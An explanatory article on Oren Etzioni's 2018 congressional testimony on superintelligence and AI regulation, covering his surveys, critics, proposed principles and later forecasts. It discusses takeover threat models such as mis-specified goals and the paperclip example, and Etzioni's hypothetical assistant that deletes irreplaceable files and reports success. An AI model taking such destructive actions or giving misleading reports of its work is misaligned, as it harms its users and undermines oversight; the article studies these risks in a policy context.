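# Oren Etzioni's 2018 congressional testimony on superintelligence and AI regulation

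## Etzioni and the dispute over AI risk, 2014 to 2017

On February 14, 2018, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni testified about artificial intelligence (AI) before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He said that machines far smarter than people were an over-hyped danger, and that government should regulate particular uses of AI but not AI research. People still discuss the testimony because legislators and researchers disagree on both points. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018), the official record of the hearing, lists him beside witnesses from Georgia Tech and the chipmaker NVIDIA. When he testified, he had been arguing his side in public for more than three years.

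### Etzioni and the Allen Institute

Etzioni was born in New York in 1964. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1991 and joined the University of Washington the same year. Much of his research was on getting software to extract knowledge from text, which he named "machine reading". His KnowItAll project, begun in 2003, gathered facts from the web on a large scale. He also founded companies, including Netbot, which Excite bought in 1997 for $35 million, and Farecast, an airfare prediction company that Microsoft bought in 2008 for $115 million.

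In September 2013 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, chose Etzioni to run a new research center, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or AI2. Etzioni led it from its start in 2014 until September 2022, according to AI2's *Oren Etzioni*. The Seattle non-profit's mission is to improve lives through high-impact AI research and engineering, according to Etzioni (2018) in *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni*. Allen funded its founding. In February 2018, the month of the hearing, he committed another $125 million, according to Pasovsky (2018) in *Why Stereo Systems Won't Turn into the Death Star*. Allen formed the institute partly to counter messages that AI is a menace, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an interview from October 2016. Etzioni therefore had a professional as well as a scientific stake in the argument, though that is no reason to think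 him wrong.

### The worry he was answering

The AI systems of the time were narrow. Each did one task, such as playing the board game Go, and engineers had to rebuild or retrain it before it could do another. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence, would handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human abilities in nearly all of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

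Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, tied these ideas together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A machine of human-level ability might build a better machine, which might do the same, until people were far behind. If its designers had specified its goal badly, it could do enormous damage by pursuing exactly that goal. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes the harm as a side effect that doesn't require a machine to "wake up" and hate anyone. It defends early research because safety work would probably take several decades, whether or not the machines were close. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-writers warned in May 2014 that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, compared building AI to summoning a demon,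 and Etzioni later opened a lecture with that line, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017). Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the idea that AI could threaten humanity to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing in 1951.

### The 2014 essay

Etzioni replied on December 9, 2014, in "AI Won't Exterminate Us", an essay for the online magazine Backchannel. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes its main lines. He blamed the dystopian picture on mistakenly equating intelligence with autonomy, which he compared to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Programs in 2014 could not read elementary school textbooks or pass a fourth-grader's science test, and he expected much of what a child finds easy to remain very hard for software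 "for many years to come". He warned that fear could lead people to constrain AI without good reason and lose advances that would save lives.

The argument about calculators, if it is right, would hold however capable software became, while the argument about textbooks would no longer apply once a program passed the test. The calculator comparison also works much better against the danger shown in films, in which a machine acquires purposes of its own, than against the one Bostrom describes, in which a machine does what its makers told it to do but they told it the wrong thing.

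### The 2016 poll

Two years later Etzioni challenged the evidence on timing. Bostrom's book had drawn on a survey that *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) describes in full. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people replied. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2040, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Etzioni doubted that these were the right people to ask, and his doubt was reasonable. Of the 170, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a specialty whose members could be expected to think it achievable. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI.

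So he asked a different group. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it honors for sustained contributions, usually over ten years or more. The question repeated Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and then asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41 percent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the split:

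| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The respondents included well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on September 20, 2016, under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5 percent of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

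The article was milder than its title. Etzioni granted that surveys have limited scientific value, and he counted the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI. In an interview the same year with Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he called malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years or more. But he denied that it was near, and his evidence came from his own institute, AI2, which had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam. Eight thousand teams entered, and none scored above 60 percent.

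### Dafoe and Russell's reply

The magazine soon printed a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had been one of Hawking's co-writers in 2014. They first objected that Etzioni had attacked a claim Bostrom never made. Bostrom writes in the book that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being close, and he thought the expert surveys put too little probability on late dates.

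Dafoe and Russell objected more sharply to Etzioni's poll, in which he had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked researchers this, and more than half of the highly cited ones who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll, where he chose "more than 25 years" and was then counted among the experts who saw no threat. He and Dafoe wrote that, by the same arithmetic, the headline might have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They asked whether people should also ignore catastrophic climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years off.

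Etzioni had also remarked that pessimists forget the benefits of AI. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that an engineer who studies meltdowns has not forgotten that nuclear power makes electricity. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

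Etzioni responded on November 2, 2016. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He stood by his main point, that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data. He agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that "time will tell" on the rest. He did not explain how a question about dates could show what respondents believed about danger.

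### What a poll about timing can show

Etzioni's survey can't by itself establish whether researchers regard superintelligence as a threat. Their view of the threat depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive, how badly it might go, and how long the preparations would take. Etzioni asked only when it would arrive. The 20 fellows who answered "never" ruled out the threat, but the 54 who answered "more than 25 years" might have held any view of it, from Etzioni's to Russell's.

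A larger survey from the same spring asked one population both kinds of question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which Dafoe co-wrote, reports answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, a timeline as long as Etzioni would have predicted. Yet the group also showed real concern about risk. The median respondent put a 5 percent probability on an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 48 percent wanted society to give research on AI's risks more priority, while 12 percent wanted less. The 5 percent figure should be read with caution because people handle small probabilities badly, as AI Impacts also notes.

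The same survey supports Etzioni better than his own poll did. Respondents read an argument of Russell's about highly capable systems with badly chosen goals, then rated how valuable it was to work on that problem now, compared with other problems in the field. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, 63 percent answered "less valuable" or "much less valuable", and about 8 percent thought it more valuable. These results would have supported a claim that most experts did not think the problem urgent. The claim in the title, that they did not think it a threat, went further than any data Etzioni had.

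Etzioni was reasonably accurate on the narrower question of dates, since specialists outside the general-intelligence community did expect a longer wait. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticized the AAAI poll as too ambiguous and too coarse to support many conclusions. But when Walsh surveyed about 300 AI and robotics researchers in early 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 among AI researchers and 2065 among robotics researchers, about two decades later than the 2040 in Bostrom's book.

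Such dates are a poor basis for deciding that a risk can wait, because they vary with the wording of the question and from one survey to the next. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when every *occupation* would be automated gave a date 77 years later than those asked about every *task*, although the two questions are close to logically equivalent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey one year earlier. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

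### From risk to regulation, 2016 and 2017

Up to this point the dispute was mostly about what to believe and what to study, and few of the people in it wanted a law. In 2016 the White House asked for public comments on AI, and *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects a number of them. MIRI is a research group devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, but its director, Nate Soares, recommended against broad regulation and asked for technical research. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, told the White House that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail their work. The administration's report that October concluded that long-term fears should have little effect on current policy, because the sensible near-term steps were almost the same whether or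 not the fears were justified.

On July 15, 2017, Musk answered questions from Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", as quoted in WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). He said he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported that he wanted swift government action to oversee the technology's development. Regulators usually act after something has gone wrong, but Musk argued that this would be too late with AI, as quoted in Futurism's *Elon Musk* (2017).

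Etzioni could answer earlier warnings about AI with evidence that the danger was remote, but the demand for regulation raised the question of what he would regulate instead. AI2's list of his articles and interviews includes a January 2017 Forbes piece titled "Why Regulating AI Is A Mistake". On September 1 he answered Musk in The New York Times with "How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", which proposed his own rules for the uses of AI rather than its development.

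## What Etzioni told Congress in February 2018

Less than six months after the Times article, Etzioni took his rules to Washington. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican with a computer science degree, chaired the House Subcommittee on Information Technology and had planned three hearings on what the United States had to do to remain the world leader in AI. He invited outside experts to the first, on February 14. The second, on March 7, covered the government's own use of AI, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Hurd planned to discuss the proper roles of government and industry at the third, in April.

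The four witnesses were Amir Khosrowshahi of the chipmaker Intel, Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech, Etzioni, and Ian Buck of NVIDIA. Axios' *Tech industry aims to reassure Congress on AI* (2018) reported that the industry hoped to educate Congress about the benefits of AI and to play down many of the concerns as science fiction. Hurd already largely agreed, and said in his opening remarks that Hollywood's portrayal of AI was inaccurate. Robin Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had more ordinary concerns. She described software that some judges used to predict which defendants would reoffend. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, had found it inaccurate and biased against African Americans.

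### The written statement and the spoken one

Each witness had five minutes to speak, and Hurd put the full written statements into the record. Etzioni's two statements differ a good deal.

The written testimony is a short outline followed by a lecture Etzioni had given at the Stevens Institute of Technology on October 4, 2017. He barely edited the lecture for Congress, and the text still includes his request for a show of hands and his remark about "a techy crowd". The institute's *Artificial Intelligence Expert Etzioni* summarizes the same talk. The outline includes the line "Superintelligence is over-hyped", but the lecture never uses the word "superintelligence". He does not define the term, give a date for superintelligence or mention his 2016 poll. He also doesn't argue directly for the line, which is his best-known claim, so readers have to infer his reasons from what he says about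 other things.

He did not use the word in his spoken statement either. According to the printed record of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, he called AI a tool and suggested thinking of it as "augmented intelligence". He also said, "It's not something that's going to take over." This is a stronger claim than the written one, since a danger can get too much attention and still be real. He spent much of his five minutes on transparency, which Kelly and Isbell had just raised, and left out the distinction between intelligence and autonomy, on which most of his written case depends.

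### Narrow systems

Etzioni begins his written statement by explaining how AI worked at the time. People choose categories, such as cats, dogs and flying animals. They collect examples, turn each one into a list of numbers and label it by hand. An algorithm then looks for statistical patterns connecting the numbers to the labels and produces a model that predicts the label of the next example. Etzioni calls this step "the last mile of learning", because people have already done the rest. The same procedure can recognize speech, catch spam and keep a car on the road, and he expected much more of it over the next five or ten years.

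A system built this way can do only the task people prepared it for. Etzioni's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He imagines meeting it at a cocktail party, where it admits that it can't play poker, cross the street or explain anything about Go. It doesn't even know that it won. He calls such programs "AI savants".

Etzioni was right that AlphaGo was narrow, but it is not a good example of learning from labels. It studied human games and then improved by playing against itself, and in October 2017 its maker, DeepMind, announced a version that used no human games. The need for hand labeling was less of a limit on what machines could learn than Etzioni suggested.

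### Intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni next separates intelligence from autonomy. He calls them "orthogonal notions", meaning that a thing can have a lot of one and very little of the other. People run them together, he thinks, because the intelligence they know best is human, and humans have both. In 2014 he had given a less flattering reason, which the University of Washington quotes: "our fears of becoming irrelevant in the world". His examples sort like this:

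| Example | Intelligence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night | Low | High |
| A computer virus | None | High |
| AlphaGo | High, but only at Go | Almost none |
| His seven-year-old son | High | High |

A computer virus needs no intelligence to do damage, because it copies itself from one machine to the next. Etzioni draws the same distinction between autonomy and intelligence in weapons. He calls a weapon that launches itself, flies halfway across the world and kills somebody "the stuff of nightmares" because people are left out of the decision. Intelligence in a weapon, by contrast, might spare civilians who now die by mistake. He wanted to avoid autonomous weapons, or at least to think about them very carefully.

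The distinction is sound, because a program's skill at Go doesn't make it try to do anything else, and an unintelligent program can do great harm. But Etzioni never defines autonomy, and his examples involve several different things. AlphaGo lacks autonomy because it can't choose to play another game. The virus has autonomy because it acts without supervision, even though it can't choose its goals either. And to explain why his son has more autonomy than any AI system, Etzioni mentions the boy's abilities, such as crossing the street and speaking English.

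The virus also makes Etzioni's argument less comforting than he intended. If such a crude program can have high autonomy, an intelligent machine doesn't have to develop autonomy itself, because a programmer can connect it to the internet and let it run. A government could learn from Etzioni's distinction to watch how much freedom people give their machines, but the distinction is no assurance that people will give them little. His treatment of self-driving cars shows how easily the line between tools and autonomous machines can shift. He writes that the cars "don't decide where to go", so they remain tools, like anti-lock brakes. Yet a car that steers itself through traffic makes life-and-death decisions with no human involved, which is what frightened him about weapons.

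### The assistant that frees disk space

Etzioni also describes how a perfectly obedient machine could do harm. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to let people come to harm, and otherwise require it to follow orders. Etzioni admires the laws but thinks they are impractical, because nobody knows how to tell a computer what harm is. He imagines asking an assistant such as Alexa to free up space on his hard drive. It reports success after deleting a dataset that took him years to assemble and had no backup, as well as every copy of a funding proposal.

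He had been using a version of this story for more than twenty years. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a "softbot", or software robot, that is ordered to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Weld and Etzioni proposed a command called *dont-disturb*, which overrides a user's orders. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if everything that meets condition C at the start still meets it after every step. If C is "this file exists or has a copy on tape", the softbot must copy a file to tape before deleting it or find another way to free the space. If it can do neither, it must refuse the order. A weaker command, *restore*, tells the softbot to tidy up afterwards, but direct orders override it.

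Weld and Etzioni's proof of concept was modest because it assumed a softbot that knows everything about its starting point and is the only thing changing its world. But they called the paper "a call to arms" and wanted credible safety methods before anyone released autonomous agents. Twenty years later, a commenter on SeekingEternity's *Etzioni* (2014), a LessWrong forum post, described the paper as one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, but noted that it was not about superintelligence.

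By 2018 Etzioni had drawn a different lesson from the story, that the machine lacks common sense. He called common sense "one of the hardest things for us to give to the machine" and said that no machine had "even a modicum" of it. He illustrated the point with a picture of a man washing his car in the rain.

Lack of common sense would explain the deleted files, but so could a badly chosen goal. An assistant built only to free space might delete the dataset even if it knew its owner treasured it. Common sense would help it recognize harm, but it would still need something like the 1994 constraint to keep it from causing that harm. Bostrom also worried about badly chosen goals, so the story is closer to his case than Etzioni acknowledged.

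### The cost of slowing down

Etzioni opposed a moratorium on AI and Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots. He admitted that the idea of pausing to think about AI's unknown effects on society "can be quite appealing", and he worried about jobs, which he thought were changing at an unprecedented rate, but he expected other countries to carry on. China had declared that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin had said that the leader in AI would rule the world. (Robohub's *Isaac Asimov’s 3 laws of AI updated* also quotes Putin on "threats that are difficult to predict", which Etzioni left out.) Etzioni said the United States had "something of an edge" and would slow down "at our peril". He feared powerful AI weapons more in the hands of terrorists and rogue nations than in those of the American military.

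Etzioni also argued that AI could save lives, quoting his colleague Eric Horvitz's remark that the *absence* of AI is already killing people. He said self-driving technology could prevent many of the more than 30,000 highway deaths a year. Other systems could catch exhausted doctors' mistakes, and AI2's search engine, Semantic Scholar, might help a researcher find a cancer treatment hidden among thousands of papers.

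The argument from competition is a good one against a country stopping alone, but it has no force against countries agreeing to slow down together, a possibility Etzioni doesn't discuss. It also seems inconsistent with the end of his written statement, where he calls AI "a fancy pencil", neither good nor evil, since governments don't usually compete over such ordinary tools.

### Why cars and toys, but not AI

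In his spoken testimony, Etzioni argued against regulating AI as a field because it moves fast and has no clear boundary. "Where does software stop and AI begin?" he asked. "Is Google an AI system?" He and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, had made a similar argument in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They endorsed a Stanford study panel's view that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided".

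Cars and toys are easier to regulate. A regulator knows what a car is and what happens when it crashes. Etzioni wanted rules about what a Barbie doll with a chip in it could record and share when it talks to a child. In 2018, nearly every AI system did one job, so a regulator who knew the job knew most of what mattered.

For cars, he had the further reason that states and cities were writing their own rules. A year earlier, as many as 20 states were considering nearly 60 bills, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Industry Urges Congress to Act on Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Developers who had long discouraged federal policy were by then asking for it. A uniform rule suits manufacturers whether or not it is strict. The federal government has traditionally regulated how vehicles are designed, and the states how people drive them, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith explained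 in Nextgov's *Auto Industry Tells Congress to Pump Brakes On Self-Driving Car Regulation* (2018). Software that drives a car falls under both, so it was not obvious that the federal government should write all the rules.

In his remarks, Etzioni said that Congress should regulate self-driving cars "if only because" of the patchwork of state rules. He was offering the patchwork as a sufficient reason to act, and the rest of his testimony contains others. The scanned text of his written statement is missing words from one line, which makes him seem to want regulation "only to prevent a patchwork of state rules". Representative Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts read the start of that line aloud at the hearing: "We can and should regulate AI applications."

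### Five principles

Etzioni proposed five principles. He had left the last one, on bias, out of his earlier Times article, partly for lack of space.

1. Every AI system should have an "impregnable" off switch. He had in mind HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
2. A person should answer for what an AI system does. The laws that bind its operator or manufacturer should apply to the system too, so that nobody can excuse a crash with "My AI did it".
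3. An AI system should disclose that it is one. Bots had posed as people during the last election.
4. An AI system should respect privacy. The company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner had considered selling the maps that it draws of people's homes.
5. An AI system should not make bias worse. A program that learns from past loan decisions can exaggerate a lender's habit of turning down one race or gender.

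The off switch and the disclosure rule fit badly with his advice to regulate only applications. Both cover AI systems of every kind, so a legislature that enacted them would have to define AI, the same difficulty he had raised as an objection to regulating the field. He told Lynch that he would like to see an "AI inside" label, modeled on the "Intel inside" slogan, but did not explain which products would need one. The off switch would also be of little use in his own example of a virus, because turning off one machine does little good once the program has copied itself onto thousands.

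Human responsibility has the firmest legal basis of the five, because it extends laws that courts already apply. Etzioni says it "needs to be elaborated", and he doesn't settle who pays when a car's owner and manufacturer blame each other.

Etzioni wanted to compare a machine's bias with that of the people who now make the decision, and said that anyone who insisted on technology free of bias was going to fail. He told Kelly that people are often racist and sexist, and that studies suggest judges rule more harshly when they are hungry.

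### 80 percent or 99 percent

The five principles do not include transparency. Isbell had just told the subcommittee that people should be able to inspect an algorithm and get an explanation of its decisions. Etzioni responded by asking the members whether, for themselves or their child, they would choose a highly transparent diagnostic system that is right 80 percent of the time or a less transparent one that is right 99 percent of the time.

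Among 1,000 patients, the transparent system makes 200 mistakes and the opaque one makes 10. A law requiring transparency would lead to 190 more people being misdiagnosed, and most parents would surely choose the opaque system. Etzioni concluded that legislating transparency would be a mistake, though he hoped people would build transparent algorithms and come to prefer them.

However, Etzioni's argument depends on numbers he made up. He cited no real case in which transparency reduced accuracy by 19 points. A program can also be 99 percent accurate and still have serious faults. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a program that tells everybody they are healthy is 99 percent accurate. Or suppose that 95 of every 100 test patients are men, and the program is right about all of them but only four of the five women. It is also 99 percent accurate, but for women it is no better than the transparent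 system. Minutes earlier, Isbell had said that it helps to know if a medical AI learned to detect heart attacks mostly in men. A hospital could find these faults by careful testing, without looking inside the program, so they don't refute Etzioni. But they do mean that somebody must be required to run the tests and publish the results.

Medicine was also a favorable example, because doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was right. Kelly had been talking about courts. If a judge jails a defendant because software predicts another crime, nobody finds out whether the prediction was correct, and a defendant who can't see the reasons can't dispute them. Etzioni said all would be well as long as people made their own decisions and did not "just rubber stamp" what AI tells them, but that is hard to do when a program gives no reasons.

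### The forecasts

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had worked at MIT's AI lab in the 1990s, asked the witnesses which milestone in AI would deserve a big prize. Etzioni chose generality, meaning a system that could work across multiple tasks without being retrained for each. He said this would be "a major breakthrough" and that the field was "very far" from it. Engineers started nearly from scratch with every system, he said, setting up its architecture by hand and training it on millions of examples.

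Massie then asked how long it would be before AI passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Khosrowshahi had said twenty years or more. Etzioni called it "a test of human gullibility" and said he was afraid that machines would pass it much sooner than that. He put true human-level intelligence at "20, 25 years and beyond, effectively beyond the foreseeable future." He attached no probability to this, and the phrase covers everything from 2038 to never. Unlike "over-hyped", though, these forecasts are specific enough for events to count against them.

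When Hurd asked what basic research the big companies would not do, Etzioni replied, "Common sense." He said machines lack countless facts that everyone knows, such as that people look left and right before crossing a street, or that a hand has five fingers (the transcript reverses "hand" and "finger"). He thought this was why machines struggled to understand language and did well only where "the signal is very limited", as in Go or speech recognition. He said that trying to converse with Alexa or Siri showed how little they understood. He wanted research on language, on common sense and on systems that learn from less data. Earlier, when Kelly asked how much the government should spend on science agencies each year, Etzioni suggested "much more than China", after acknowledging that none of the witnesses was a budget expert.

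## How Congress and critics responded, 2018 to 2021

Nobody at the February 2018 hearing defended the worry about superintelligence. When Massie's question about the Turing test turned to human-level intelligence, Ian Buck of NVIDIA said worrying about it was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Massie pressed him for a guess, and he said "decades". Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech joked that machines would pass the test the day after he died. He had already told members that real AI was not the malevolent kind in science fiction, and that he doubted machines would soon match people across a wide range of tasks.

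Massie had asked about dates, but no member asked what would happen if somebody built such a machine. Hurd came closest when he asked what threats to consider besides bias and bad data, according to the transcript of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Buck said the government's data was disorganized. Isbell said designers rarely plan for adversaries, such as spammers who change their methods once a filter has learned them. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel said he was "very, very optimistic" that researchers were dealing with the problems the panel had listed. The members could easily have left thinking that all experts agreed with Etzioni about superintelligence, although Stuart Russell and others did not.

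### Labels and privacy

Khosrowshahi, the witness who openly disagreed with Etzioni, wanted less regulation than he did and objected to the "AI inside" label. He said California had put cancer warnings on so many things that people learned nothing from them. He then used Etzioni's example of the two diagnostic systems to ask whether people would prefer a labeled system that performed worse or an unlabeled one that performed better. That comparison fails because a label doesn't make a diagnosis less accurate. His point about warnings is better, because Etzioni himself had said that nobody could tell where software stops and AI begins, so a label for everything with AI in it might soon be on all software. Khosrowshahi preferred self-regulation, though he granted that some problems might need legislation.

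Stephen Lynch had started this exchange by asking how Etzioni's rules would protect Americans' private information. Etzioni left the details to Congress and suggested limits on where the data from talking dolls, robot vacuum cleaners and Alexa could go. Hackers had recently stolen the records of about 145 million people from Equifax, a credit reporting company, and Lynch feared that breaking into more capable AI systems would do far more damage. Etzioni agreed that these were "scary realities", but answered with the argument from competition, that if the country became too defensive, "we're just going to lose." He didn't explain how to protect anyone's data. Etzioni had given a more useful answer earlier, when he blamed the Equifax theft on human error and asked what consequences the people responsible would face.

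Isbell thought the main problem was how much data people give away through their phones and cars, and that AI was secondary. Lynch replied that he was worried precisely because AI could make sense of that data.

### The Hurd and Kelly report

In September 2018 the subcommittee's two leaders set out their conclusions from the three hearings in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They cite Etzioni as saying that systems able to work across many tasks were still underdeveloped, and that privacy rules should fit individual applications of AI, a view he shared with Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association. Ben Buchanan, a Harvard researcher, had wanted companies to design stronger safeguards into their systems. Hurd and Kelly recommended that agencies find out how existing privacy laws apply to AI products and update the regulations where necessary, which is close to what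 Etzioni wanted.

Their advice has much the same effect as his rule that government should regulate applications and leave research alone, though they never state that rule. Their main recommendation was more federal money for research. They noted that China's spending on research and development had risen 200 percent from 2000 to 2015, and that the National Science Foundation's leaders expected it to pass American spending by the end of 2018. On regulation, they wanted government to first check whether existing rules covered a risk, and add to those rules only if they fell short.

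Hurd and Kelly were more cautious about regulation than Etzioni, who wanted federal rules for cars and toys. They wanted a widely accepted standard for measuring the safety of AI products before any new regulation, and they cited the government's hands-off treatment of the internet in the 1990s as a model. They did not recommend an off switch or a label. On transparency, they followed Isbell, not Etzioni, and said that agencies using AI for consequential decisions about people should make sure the algorithms can be inspected.

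The dangers the report covers are lost jobs, invasion of privacy, bias and malicious use. All its examples come from narrow AI, so it offers Congress no advice about human-level systems.

### A hearing on human-level AI

On June 26, 2018, two House science subcommittees held a hearing on the difference between narrow and general AI, recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, said in her opening remarks that human-level AI was decades away and that her constituents had "less existential" concerns. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, thought human-level AI was unlikely "for decades if at all".

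Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, disagreed, citing the growth in computing power. The amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. This was a 300,000-fold increase, compared with the 12-fold increase expected from the usual improvement in computer chips. He expected this growth to last at least five more years. He didn't know whether it would be enough to produce human-level AI, but said that "we can't confidently rule it out". Persons answered that many people in the field were mildly skeptical, because human intelligence is hard to imitate and nobody has defined it well.

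Etzioni had judged how far off human-level AI was by what machines still could not do, while Brockman judged it by how fast their computing power was growing. Neither method could give a date, because nobody knew how much computing power human-level AI would need or how long machines would go on failing at common sense. But Brockman was making the weaker claim, since his argument required only that the date be uncertain, not that it be far off, as Etzioni's did.

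Etzioni and Brockman differed less on what government should do. Brockman mainly asked it to measure progress in AI, and he saw no need for a new agency. However, his written statement defines the technology OpenAI was working toward as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This poses a difficulty for Etzioni, who had told the other committee that a machine could have intelligence without autonomy, because OpenAI was planning to build machines with both.

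### Harm without a wish to take over

Brockman also told the subcommittees that machines might pursue goals "mis-specified by their operator", and compared this to what happened to the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. Etzioni's critics had made this point before. Those who wrote at length against his position were mostly responding to his magazine articles, but their objections also apply to his testimony.

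Etzioni had assured Congress that AI is not "going to take over". Dafoe and Russell had argued in 2016 that the danger comes from giving objectives to a process that is better at achieving them than the people who set them, when those people may be unable to predict or reverse what it does. The machine doesn't have to become conscious or malevolent. They traced the problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and said that it was still unsolved. The best-known illustration is Bostrom's, from 2003. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask* describes it as a superintelligent robot that has the job of making paper clips and turns the whole world into a paper clip factory.

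The assistant that deletes files in Etzioni's own example does harm in the same way, so his separation of intelligence from autonomy doesn't answer the objection. He could fairly reply that the robot does harm only if somebody lets it act in the world without supervision, and that people can decide not to, but then safety depends on the restraint of everyone who owns such a machine.

### The four canaries

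Etzioni returned to the subject in February 2020 with an article in MIT Technology Review, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He later explained in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview with the director of a Stanford AI institute, that he was tired of "speculative back and forth". Some people said human-level AI might come in five years and he said it was a long way off, but it is very hard to prove a negative. So he asked what people would see first if he was wrong. He called these early signs canaries, after the birds miners once took underground to warn them of gas.

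The article names four canaries:

1. *An AI system formulates its own learning problems.* A teenager who wants independence decides to learn to drive, notices that her parking is bad, and practices it. Machines did none of this, because people still did most of the work for them. Etzioni compared machine learning to the way baby penguins "fish", by swallowing what their parents have caught and chewed.
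2. *Cars drive themselves as well as people do.* Driving requires life-and-death decisions in real time, and AI could fail badly in unusual situations, such as when a person in a wheelchair crosses the street. He favored using limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accidents, but these would not count.
3. *An AI system does a doctor's job.* Software already read medical images with superhuman accuracy. A doctor also has to interview patients, think about complications and consult colleagues.
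4. *A machine holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic.* Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." To answer, it would have had to work out that "it" meant the trophy.

Etzioni excluded victories in games because he credited them to the programmers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, had learned Go in a few hours but had hardly broadened its abilities since 2017. He also excluded the full Turing test because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence, and many computer scientists believed that superintelligence would follow quickly.

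AI had not yet reached any of Etzioni's four "canaries", the milestones he thought would warn of human-level AI, and he thought it was still decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old. If AI reached one, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design robust off switches and decide what AI must never do. He seems to have reasoned that each milestone requires only some of what human-level AI requires, so AI should reach it well before human-level AI arrives, but he didn't estimate how long before.

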